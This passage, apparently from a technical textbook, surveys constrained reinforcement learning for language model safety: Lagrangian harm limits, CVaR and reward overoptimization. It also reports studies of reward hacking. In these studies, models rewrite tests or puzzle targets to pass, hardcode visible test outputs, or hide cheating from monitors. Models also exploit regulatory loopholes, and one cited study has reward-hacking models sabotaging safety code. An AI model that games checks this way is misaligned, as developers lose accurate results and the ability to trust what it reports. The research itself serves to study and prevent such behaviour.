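Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They could not guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in two later rounds. They enforced these limits with the Lagrangian method. The algorithm divides the score by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, which keeps a large multiplier from making the updates too large, as the softmax weights do for game characters. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4.

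The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, a practice called *red-teaming*. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's answers after the third round. Human ratings of helpfulness also improved. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The improvement comes from the limit, the new prompts and the fresh human judgements together, so it does not measure the effect of the limit alone.

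### Seven fixed weights, and a later correction

To test the limit itself, Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They plotted how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to Alpaca-7B's, but did not print the scores. Training with weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and training with weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes, but the adjusted multiplier still did better. As with the simulated robots, however, the search was coarse, and the best weight may lie between those tested.

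Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found that a fixed penalty weight can match a limit. The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about text and images. Both reward and cost came from another AI model's estimates of the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal. The training limited harmful answers to harmful requests and over-cautious refusals of harmless ones, with the limit on refusals set at 10%.

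An independent AI judge then assessed the answers to 1,037 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look risky:

| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.1% | 3% |
| No limit and no extra penalty | 12.2% | 4% |
| Harm limit of 20% | 12.0% | 2% |
| Harm limit of 10% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Harm limit of 5% | 6.5% | 3% |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 12.0% | 4% |
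| Fixed weight of 2 | 8.1% | 5% |
| Original model, instructed to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |

The fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the 10% limit, but Han knew to try 2 only because the multiplier had peaked there in the run with the limit. The multiplier settled at 1.42 by the end of that run, and a fixed weight of 1.42 hardly reduced harm. With a different scoring model, the weight of 2 left 9.7% of answers harmful, compared with 7.1% for a limit whose cost estimates Han had corrected. The later evidence therefore supports the practical argument that limits save a search for the right weight more than it supports the claim that fixed weights are inherently worse.

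Most of these figures come from single runs. Over three runs, the 10% limit reduced harmful answers from 11.0% to 7.5% on average, but in one run it made almost no difference.

### What moves the refusal rate

Tightening the harm limit from 20% to 5% hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests. There were 100 of these requests, so one percentage point is a single answer. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.9% to 53.9%, so the model became more selective rather than more cautious in general.

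The reward probably helped keep needless refusals low, because on harmless requests it favoured useful answers and penalised refusals, whatever the limits were. When Han dropped the refusal limit in a run with the other scoring model, needless refusals stayed at 3%.

The last row of the table shows why a harm rate should be read alongside a refusal rate. The untrained model with a simple instruction had the lowest harm rate, but it refused a quarter of the harmless requests.

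### When the multiplier changes nothing

Many recent language models are trained with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that prompts with widely spread rewards do not dominate training. Han shows that this division can cancel a multiplier.

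Suppose the model writes four answers to a harmful request. Two have a harm probability of 0.1 and two have 0.5. The reward is 1 minus this probability, and the penalty is the multiplier times the same probability.

| | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the safer answers | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score of the riskier answers | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Training signal with division | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
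| Training signal without division | +0.2 and −0.2 | +1 and −1 |

With the division, the signal is the same at any multiplier. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% without any limit. One remedy is to leave out the division. Roger Girgis and colleagues proposed another in 2026, Constrained GRPO, which standardises reward and cost separately and then applies the multiplier. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separation to train robots that act on images and written instructions.

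A limit can also fail because the scoring model gets the average wrong. The multiplier responds to the measured rate, so if training settles at the limit,

true rate = limit − average error of the measurement.

One of Han's scoring models overestimated the refusal rate by 16 points, giving 18% when it was 2%. To meet the 10% limit, the true rate would have had to be −6%, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising, and the pressure to refuse less worked against the harm limit. Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled answers. With this correction, Constrained GRPO reduced harmful answers to 4.8% on average over three runs, compared with 7.6% without the correction and 8.9% for ordinary GRPO. The corrected version also refused needlessly slightly more often, at 4.0%, compared with 2.7% and 1.3% respectively.

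A fixed penalty is less exposed to this kind of error because it only requires the scoring model to rank answers correctly, while a limit also requires its average score to be right.

### Cheaper methods, and agents with a budget

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF takes a lot of computation because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. One successor, SafeDPO, replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

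Limits are also useful for agents that spend money or computing time over many turns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets out several ways to keep such agents within a budget that changes from task to task. The strictest withholds the whole reward from any attempt that overspends. Another subtracts a penalty with a fixed weight of one half. The constrained versions limit how often the agent may overspend, with a separate limit and multiplier for each size of budget. With a single overall limit, an agent could overspend on most of its small budgets and make up for it by staying within the large ones.

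### Rare severe answers

A limit on average harm permits occasional severe harm from a language model, as it does from a robot. Safe RLHF makes this easier because safe answers have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Suppose nine answers each have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 15, which means it is almost certainly harmful. The average is −3, so the model still meets the stricter of the two limits that Dai and colleagues used.

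Counting only the cost above zero for each prompt would stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. The nine safe answers would then count as 0 and the average would be 1.5, which exceeds the limit of zero. This is the penalty on excess cost described earlier, applied to each answer separately. Three mildly harmful answers with a cost of 5 each would still count the same as one extremely harmful answer with a cost of 15.

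Researchers who care about the worst cases often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which averages only a chosen share of outcomes, the worst ones. For the ten answers above, the CVaR of the worst 10% is 15. In practice, CVaR can be much higher than the ordinary average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested simulated robots on three navigation tasks and found that the worst 10% of episodes reached between 4.4 and 18.2 times the safety limit. On the two tasks where the worst episodes were furthest over the limit, ordinary Lagrangian training with a stricter limit was enough to bring those episodes within the real one, and the robots still did their tasks.

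Risk-averse RLHF trains a language model on its worst answers instead of its average one. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its objective as the average score of the worst-scoring fraction of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method beat standard RLHF on measures of toxic language. Risk-averse RLHF changes what the model maximises but does not set a harm limit.

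Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, put a limit on the whole range of costs. They sort the answers of the original model and the new one from least to most harmful and compare them position by position. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher at any position, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. An example with ten answers each shows how this differs from an average:

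| | Cost of each of nine answers | Cost of the worst answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| New model | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

The new model is better on average but fails the dominance test because its worst answer is worse. Chittepu and colleagues use a weaker condition in training. It adds up the improvements, leaving out positions where the new model got worse, and requires the total to reach a threshold. Here the nine improvements average 0.9 per answer, so the new model would pass a threshold of 0.5.

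The designer can close this gap by giving more weight to the most harmful positions. If only the worst 10% count, the new model shows no improvement, so it fails. Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing the weights to suit the use, for example with almost no tolerance for harm in medicine. Their models gave more harmless answers than models trained with Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and were still competitive in helpfulness.

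A model may also appear to meet its limit only because of a lucky sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not guaranteeing that the trained model is within the limit, and requires the model to meet it with high probability. Suppose the limit is 5% and 16 of 400 test answers are harmful. The measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6%, so the model fails at 95% confidence. The guarantee still applies to average cost, so it does not rule out a few severe answers.

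Users can also ask more than once. In one of Han's tests, the corrected limit reduced the share of attacks that succeeded at least once in three attempts from 19.2% to 10.3%, which is still well above the harm rate for single answers.

### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can learn to raise its helpfulness score without improving its answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples such as writing long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeating rare tokens that raise the score.

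Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop training from pushing scores too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human opinion. When they trained the model on either score alone, this measured quality rose at first and then fell. They call the score at which measured quality peaks the *proxy point*.

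In the most successful version, the model had to bring both scores to their proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Each score had a multiplier between −1 and 1, which rose while the score was below its proxy point and fell while it was above. A positive multiplier rewarded the model for raising the score, while a negative one penalised further increases. Unlike the hospital robot's multiplier, these could be negative because too high a score was also a fault.

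This version produced better text than ordinary training with fixed weights, although Moskovitz and colleagues gave both methods ten preliminary runs to find their settings. It also held up better when they trained three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the location of the proxy point matters. That location also depends on the combination of scores, because the best pair of targets differed from the peaks found for each score separately.

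A search during training can find the targets in a single run, but it must check the real quality measure repeatedly. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to this measure. Their experiment used a formula for it, but measuring quality for a commercial assistant would require asking people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model that is a language model, and repeats the search several times to pick the most cautious target.

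### Fooling the cost model

A learned cost model can be exploited in the same way as a learned reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a score into systematic exploitation. Safe RLHF's cost models correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two, after red-teaming had added harder prompts. If the language model learns to give harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as safe, it can do so and stay within any limit.

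The multiplier can make this worse. When the cost model misses harmful answers, the measured cost falls and the algorithm lowers the multiplier, whereas a fixed penalty would stay in force. Han imitated such errors by shrinking the harm estimates without changing their order. The limit appeared to be met almost from the start, the multiplier returned to zero, and the final model gave harmful answers as often as one trained without a limit.

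Tests may not reveal the problem if they use the same cost model as training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used one cost model both to train its language models and to grade them. It acknowledged that the cost model might misjudge answers, and also used GPT-4 to assess them. Even independent judges disagree. For one of Han's models, a judge that read only the text found 7.1% of answers harmful, while one that also saw the images found 12.6%. The text-only judge missed 28% of the answers that a human annotator considered harmful.

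Dai and colleagues reduced the risk by retraining the cost model on fresh human judgements in every round. They also compared versions of the language model saved during training and chose one from before the model had begun to exploit the scores. Each round took annotators about two weeks, plus a week of quality control. During the 10 to 20 hours of training that followed, the language model could again drift towards answers that nobody had judged.

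## Penalising language models that cheat on their tests

The reward models in the previous section estimate which answers people would prefer. In programming and mathematics, developers can often use an automatic check instead. For example, a language model that writes a program receives a reward if the program passes a set of tests.

A model can earn this reward without doing the task. It may tamper with the check, for instance by deleting a test that its program fails. It may also pass the check with a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs instead of calculating them.

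Reinforcement learning seems to make such cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the cheating rates were 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the comparison covers only one family of models. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argue that modern models' abilities can make the old loophole problems worse.

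Cheating on tests may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude models learned to cheat on coding tests. The models then sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated settings.

### A puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa and colleagues built a small test environment in which cheating is easy to recognise. The model receives several numbers and must add, subtract, multiply or divide them to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96 and a target of 57, one solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

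The puzzle comes as two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a test that checks the answer. The model returns both files and earns a reward of 1 if the test passes, plus a reward for correct formatting. It can therefore earn the reward of 1 by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the test.

Two models cheated on the puzzle above. One reached 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175. The other concluded from its failed attempts that no solution existed, and rewrote the test to accept any answer.

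The researchers check every answer a second time against the original numbers and target, which the model cannot change. They call the result of this second check the *true reward*, and they count an answer as a cheat if it passes the model's own version of the test but fails the second check.

### How cheating took hold

Six of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning never learned to cheat. One of the six, Alibaba's open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at the puzzle instead.

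Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate a stronger model's answers. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Following common practice, they kept only the answers that passed the test. This filter removes honest failures but keeps successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 answers.

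After imitating these answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still hardly ever cheated. It began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and by the end it cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the test. Its true success rate fell as it cheated more. But Llama-3.1-8B, a similarly sized model from Meta, hardly cheated at all after the same preparation.

### A flat penalty for every cheat

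The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for each cheat. A solved puzzle still earned 1 and a failed test 0, while a cheat earned 1 − p.

At all three sizes, a cheat still earns more than an honest failure. If honest attempts succeed with probability q, they earn q on average, so they beat cheating only if q is above 1 − p:

| Penalty | Reward for a cheat | Success rate above which honest attempts earn more |
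|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |

A model could earn even more by trying each puzzle honestly and cheating only when it fails, as o4-mini did. For any penalty below 1, this policy earns the highest possible reward, so a perfectly trained model would still cheat on every puzzle it couldn't solve.

The penalties worked better than this suggests, with all three bringing the cheating rate below 20%. Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. The true success rate recovered and kept rising throughout training. The trained policy behaved better than its reward function required, as with some of the self-driving cars.

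The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks that were not used in training. Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, and LeetCodeDataset, which contains harder ones. They showed the model up to three tests per problem, hid the others, and had another language model look for solutions that merely copied the visible answers. One HumanEval problem asked for the largest divisor of a given number other than the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a program that always returned 1.

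Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, it fell from 14% to 3%. The HumanEval share was 3% before any training on the puzzle, so the largest penalty prevented about two-thirds of the increase. These rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators on only 86% of this model's HumanEval solutions.

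The model had cheated on the puzzle by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers into its programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, and the penalty seems to have weakened that tendency as well as the particular trick.

### Clean examples, warnings and inoculation

The same model also served to compare the penalty with three other remedies:

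| Remedy | Cheating | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | below 20% | recovers and keeps rising |
| Instruction not to change the test | below 20%, sooner than with a penalty | about 40% with mild wording, zero with strict wording |
| Inoculation prompting | near 100% in training, almost none afterwards | drops early, then partly recovers |
| Removing cheats from the examples | near zero throughout | about 78%, the highest |

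With the strict instruction, the model stopped cheating but also stopped solving puzzles.

*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach. Developers use the training prompt to tell the model that the test has a loophole and how to use it, then leave this text out after training. The model learns to cheat when prompted to, and in the experiment it rarely cheated without such a prompt.

Filtering the cheats out of o4-mini's answers before the model imitated them worked best. Filtering requires someone to check a fixed set of answers once, while a penalty requires judging every answer throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues therefore recommend filtering where developers can verify the examples, and a penalty otherwise. Filtering would not have helped the two models that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

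The penalty experiment benefited from a perfect detector. It compared each answer with the original puzzle, so it caught every cheat and never flagged an honest solution. A designer with such a detector could simply reward only true solutions, which is equivalent to setting the penalty to 1.

The researchers point out that a simpler detector would also have worked. Passing the test without a solution requires altering the puzzle or the test, so a program that compares the files before and after would find every cheat. They also suggest making the test read-only, which would work like an action mask. Neither measure would stop the model from copying the expected outputs, as it did on HumanEval.

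### When the detector makes mistakes

In most programming tasks, the designer has to rely on an imperfect detector. Suppose it catches a share c of cheats and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts. An answer that passes earns R, and a flagged answer loses P. A cheat then earns R − cP on average and an honest attempt earns qR − fP, so honest attempts earn more if

P × (c − f) > R × (1 − q).

With a perfect detector and R = 1, this is the same condition as in the puzzle. The penalty must be larger if the detector is less reliable or the task is harder.

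In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties on programming problems whose tests the model could replace with its own. A pass earned 3, and code that ran earned another 0.5. One experiment used an artificial detector that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. If honest attempts passed 35% of the time and flagged attempts lost 3, an honest attempt would earn 1.25 on average, compared with 0.8 for a cheat. With a detector that was right 70% of the time, the penalty would have to be at least 4.9 to keep cheating from earning more.

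Even without a detector, fewer runs ended in cheating when the problems were easier, because a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from cheating. All runs ended in cheating on a problem set where the model's initial success rate was 20%, compared with 60% of runs on a set where it was 49%.

Realistic detectors did worse than the artificial one, even when they were at least as accurate before training. When Wong and colleagues based the penalty on realistic detectors, most runs still ended with the model cheating. A penalty of half the reward for a pass did not reduce cheating. Penalties of up to twice that reward, scaled by the detector's score, suppressed cheating more effectively, but in 40% of runs the model almost stopped giving correct answers.

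*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier paper on the same kind of loophole, had reported more promising results. Its best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and caused no significant increase in cheating, although it also warned about imperfect detectors and large differences between runs. Wong and colleagues got better results on two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies, where they used a more sensitive detector, easier problems and, in some versions, a more capable judge. They still found no method that removed cheating completely without affecting performance.

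Penalising whatever a monitor flags can remove the visible signs of cheating without stopping the cheating, a risk that *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also raises.

Their own experiments show how much the size of the penalty matters when the detector is good. They trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, on programming-contest problems and told it to pass the tests by any means necessary. A detector scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for signs of cheating, and the reward was 1 for passing minus the penalty weight times this score. The table shows results from one set of runs, on problems the model had not trained on.

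| Penalty weight | Cheats among passing answers | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a penalty weight of 0.5, a successful cheat earned at least 0.5 even if the detector was certain about it, while an honest failure earned nothing. Honest attempts could earn more on average only if they succeeded more than half the time, and even the most honest models succeeded only about 30% of the time. This probably explains why penalties of 0.5 or less failed here but worked in the number puzzle, where a model trained on clean examples solved 78% of problems. At a weight of 1, cheating fell to zero when Jiang and colleagues trained the model for two to three times as long.

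The largest weight was ten times the reward for passing, yet it did not make the model over-cautious. In μRTS, a penalty equal to the reward was enough to stop agents from harvesting. The language model had an easier start because it could already earn rewards by solving some problems honestly. Some honest passes were still incorrect, however. With strong penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

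None of these experiments set a limit on how often the model could cheat. The Lagrangian method could have replaced the search for a penalty weight, but its limit would apply only to the cheating the detector finds. If the detector catches half of all cheats, a 1% limit on detected cheats allows an actual cheating rate of 2%.

### Penalties written during training

The detectors above look for known kinds of cheating. In counselling or story writing, no test exists, so developers train against a reward model without knowing which features of an answer it scores too highly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a language model to find these features and write penalties for them during training.

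Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that scored above average for their prompt, since training already discourages the others. Each flaw must appear in answers to at least two prompts, and the model describes it in a sentence or two, precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single answer.

The language model then compares each proposal with the penalties already in force and discards it if one of them covers the same behaviour. Without this step, an answer could lose points twice for one flaw. At most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller language model checks every answer against the whole list, and the answer receives

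reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty is removed from the list once no answer in a sample triggers it. Baldo and colleagues used the same weight, 0.5, for both tasks, although by the end of training the reward model's scores were around 1 in counselling and 12 in story writing.

They trained each model for 200 steps and measured quality with separate benchmarks:

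| Training | Counselling, scale of 1 to 6: best, final | Stories, scale of 0 to 100: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. Eventually, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the reward model's final score was lower, but quality was higher and fell less after its peak.

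Language models did all the grading, and one of them also played the patients. The main grader was the same model that had proposed the penalties, which could have biased the grades in the method's favour. When two other models graded the same counselling conversations, the method's advantage was at least as large.

### Did new tricks keep appearing?

The language model kept adding new penalties to the list almost until the end. It wrote 20 penalties for counselling, between steps 5 and 187, and 15 for story writing, between steps 10 and 180. Six of the counselling penalties came in the last 50 steps.

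There were probably fewer distinct tricks than penalties. At least five of the 20 counselling penalties describe replies that explain, without being asked, how an exercise works or why a symptom matters. The check for duplicates evidently missed some, so one long explanation could trigger several penalties at once.

Many of the later tricks were also rare, and some disappeared within a few training steps of being penalised. The most common ones, such as asking several questions at once, became less frequent but never disappeared. At the end of training, the average counselling reply still triggered almost two penalties, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties.

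Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They trained a new one on the original 30,000 examples plus about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the better reply triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one. When they used it to train the counselling model, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising. Most of the penalties written during this run differed from the earlier ones, so correcting the known flaws had left others for the model to exploit. Loopholes also kept accumulating through 100 rounds of patching in the simulated legal systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026).

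As Baldo and colleagues acknowledge, an evolving list can only include penalties for behaviour that has already appeared in the model's answers. The language model that writes the penalties also has to identify the behaviour as a flaw. If it mistakes harmful advice for good counselling, as the reward model does, it never writes a penalty for that advice.

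## Simulated laws and a twentyfold penalty

Laws have the same weakness as Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties, because legislators often close a loophole only after somebody has used it. In 2026 Liu and colleagues, from King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models in simulated legal systems to see whether the models would find such loopholes. In one experiment with their test environment, SocioHack, they multiplied the penalties by up to 20.

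### Regulations as reward functions

SocioHack has 72 environments. Each gives the model a role, a list of rules, a task and a table of points. In a social-media environment, for example, the model gains 1 point per 1,000 views and 20 points for content that reaches its audience. It loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if the platform suspends its account.

The model writes a plan in ordinary language. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, is the simulator. It identifies which actions from a fixed list the plan involves, predicts their consequences, and adds up the points. Its predictions use details of the environment that the first model isn't given.

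Liu and colleagues rebuilt 32 of the environments from real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, and removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. For another 20, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write regulations with a planted loophole, such as a threshold that people can stay just below. They then moved these 20 to fantasy worlds so that a model could not rely on what it had read about real institutions. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) gives the example of a hospital that became a "restoration sanctum".

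The removed amendments serve as the answer key. Gemini also judges whether any of the model's plans exploits the loophole that an amendment closed. *Recall* is the share of amendments whose loophole the model rediscovered. *Precision* is the share of the model's plans that match at least one amendment.

### How much the model found

The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. In each environment it went through ten rounds of reinforcement learning and wrote six plans per round. The prompt asked for a high score and did not mention loopholes. On the real regulations, recall was 61.25% and precision was 90.85%. If every environment has ten amendments, as the airline one does, that recall means the model rediscovered 196 out of 320. Four smaller models had recall between 46% and 52%.

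Much of this discovery did not depend on reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans per environment. The table shows recall:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, 60 separate plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Untrained model, prompted again after each new rule | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
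| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters good plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training raised the model's recall by 7.5 percentage points on real regulations but lowered it by 8.5 points on the fantasy versions. Liu and colleagues stress that only reinforcement learning achieved both high recall and high precision on the real regulations.

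The model had probably read about many of the real amendments, but memory cannot fully explain its results, because the model also found about half of the loopholes in the invented regulations. Training on only the real regulations led to higher recall on the invented ones than training on the invented ones did.

Clark finds the results unsurprising and regards the tasks as tests of ability with "some dash of grey morality". A model that tries to score as many points as the rules allow is doing what the prompt asked. But the same model often refused when the researchers explicitly told it to hack the system and find a loophole. When they asked for a high score instead, it almost never refused, though its plans still exploited loopholes.

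### Multiplying the penalties

For the penalty experiment, Liu and colleagues multiplied only the negative entries in each table of points by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20, and trained the model on all 32 real regulations at each setting. With a multiplier of 20, a suspended account loses 2,000 points instead of 100.

Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole, but recall changed little. Even at a weight of 20, the model found most of the historical loopholes. Removing the penalties also made little difference.

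The arithmetic of the score explains why. A plan earns

score = gains − weight × losses.

A plan that exploits a loophole without breaking a rule may have no losses, just like an honest plan. If the loophole plan gains 80 points and the honest one 40, the loophole plan leads by 40 whatever the penalty weight, because even 20 times zero is zero. A constraint that limits removals and suspensions would not rule out the loophole plan either.

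In the programming experiments described earlier, larger penalties worked when a good detector identified the cheating. SocioHack penalizes bad outcomes such as a suspension, but nothing in its table of points identifies a loophole. The model would have made a poor detector. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, argues that when a designer penalises an agent's best plan, the next best is often a very similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. According to the article, this is likely when the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the possible actions are too varied to list, and nobody can state exactly which results are good. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check all nine squares and confirm that banning the centre leaves no near-copy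 of it, but nobody can check every way of trading shares or selling medicines.

### Rewards that depend on rank

During training, SocioHack bases an answer's reward on its rank among the six answers to the same prompt, so a heavier penalty matters only if it changes that ranking.

Other researchers have used ranks for different reasons. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the best answer in a group a training signal of 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between, because they trust the order of a reward model's scores more than their size. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace an answer's score with the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. The new scores have a known distribution, so the training target can be calculated exactly. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) used ranks so that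 changing the scores without changing their order would not affect training.

Multiplying every score by 20 preserves the order. Multiplying only the losses may not, as a made-up group of six plans for the social-media environment shows:

| Plan | Gains | Losses | Weight 1: score (rank) | Weight 5: score (rank) | Weight 20: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no rule broken | 80 | 0 | 80 (2) | 80 (1) | 80 (1) |
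| Loophole, content removed | 100 | 10 | 90 (1) | 50 (2) | −100 (4) |
| Good honest plan | 40 | 0 | 40 (3) | 40 (3) | 40 (2) |
| Weaker honest plan | 30 | 0 | 30 (4) | 30 (4) | 30 (3) |
| Poor plan, content removed | 20 | 10 | 10 (5) | −30 (5) | −180 (5) |
| Spam, account suspended | 50 | 100 | −50 (6) | −450 (6) | −1,950 (6) |

When the weight rises from 1 to 20, the plan that got its content removed drops from first place to fourth. The loophole that breaks no rule now ranks first, so training favours it more strongly than before. Above a weight of 7, every plan with a loss ranks below every plan without one, and further increases change nothing.

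The example also suggests why heavier penalties delayed the first loophole. Early plans may combine a promising idea with a mistake that triggers a penalty. These plans rank low when the penalty weight is high, so training does less to push the model toward a version of the idea without the mistake.

Using scores instead of ranks would not have removed the problem. If the algorithm divided the differences between scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, the loophole that breaks no rule would lead the good honest plan by 0.86 standard deviations at a weight of 1. At a weight of 20, it would lead by only 0.06, because most of the spread would come from the suspended account. The model would learn to avoid suspension but would learn very little about the difference between an honest plan and a loophole.

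*Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on predicting crystal structures, describes the same effect for a penalty on invalid structures. With a larger penalty, more of the training signal goes to separating valid from invalid answers, which the model has mostly learned to do already, and less goes to separating good valid answers from mediocre ones. The share of valid structures hardly changed across the three penalty sizes tested. Each size had only one run, and the effect was probably small because few structures were invalid.

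Recall in SocioHack stayed flat, but a heavier penalty could still have made exploitative plans rarer, because a loophole counts as found even if only one plan in 60 uses it. The programming experiments instead measured how often models cheated, so their results are not directly comparable with SocioHack's.

In three of the environments, Liu and colleagues also tried changes to training that do not depend on the rules. Average recall without these changes was 70%. Making the model's answers less varied reduced recall to 57% at the strongest setting, probably because the model explored fewer ideas. A penalty for moving away from the original model, of the kind used in RLHF, left recall between 67% and 73% at all five weights.

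### Turning each loophole into a rule

SocioHack also uses something similar to a constraint. When a plan exploits a loophole, Gemini writes a rule against it, called a *patch*, and adds it to the rules in the prompt. A later plan that breaks any of these rules earns zero reward. The model therefore can't gain by breaking a rule and accepting the loss, as it could with a penalty.

To see whether patching would eventually exhaust the loopholes, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments:

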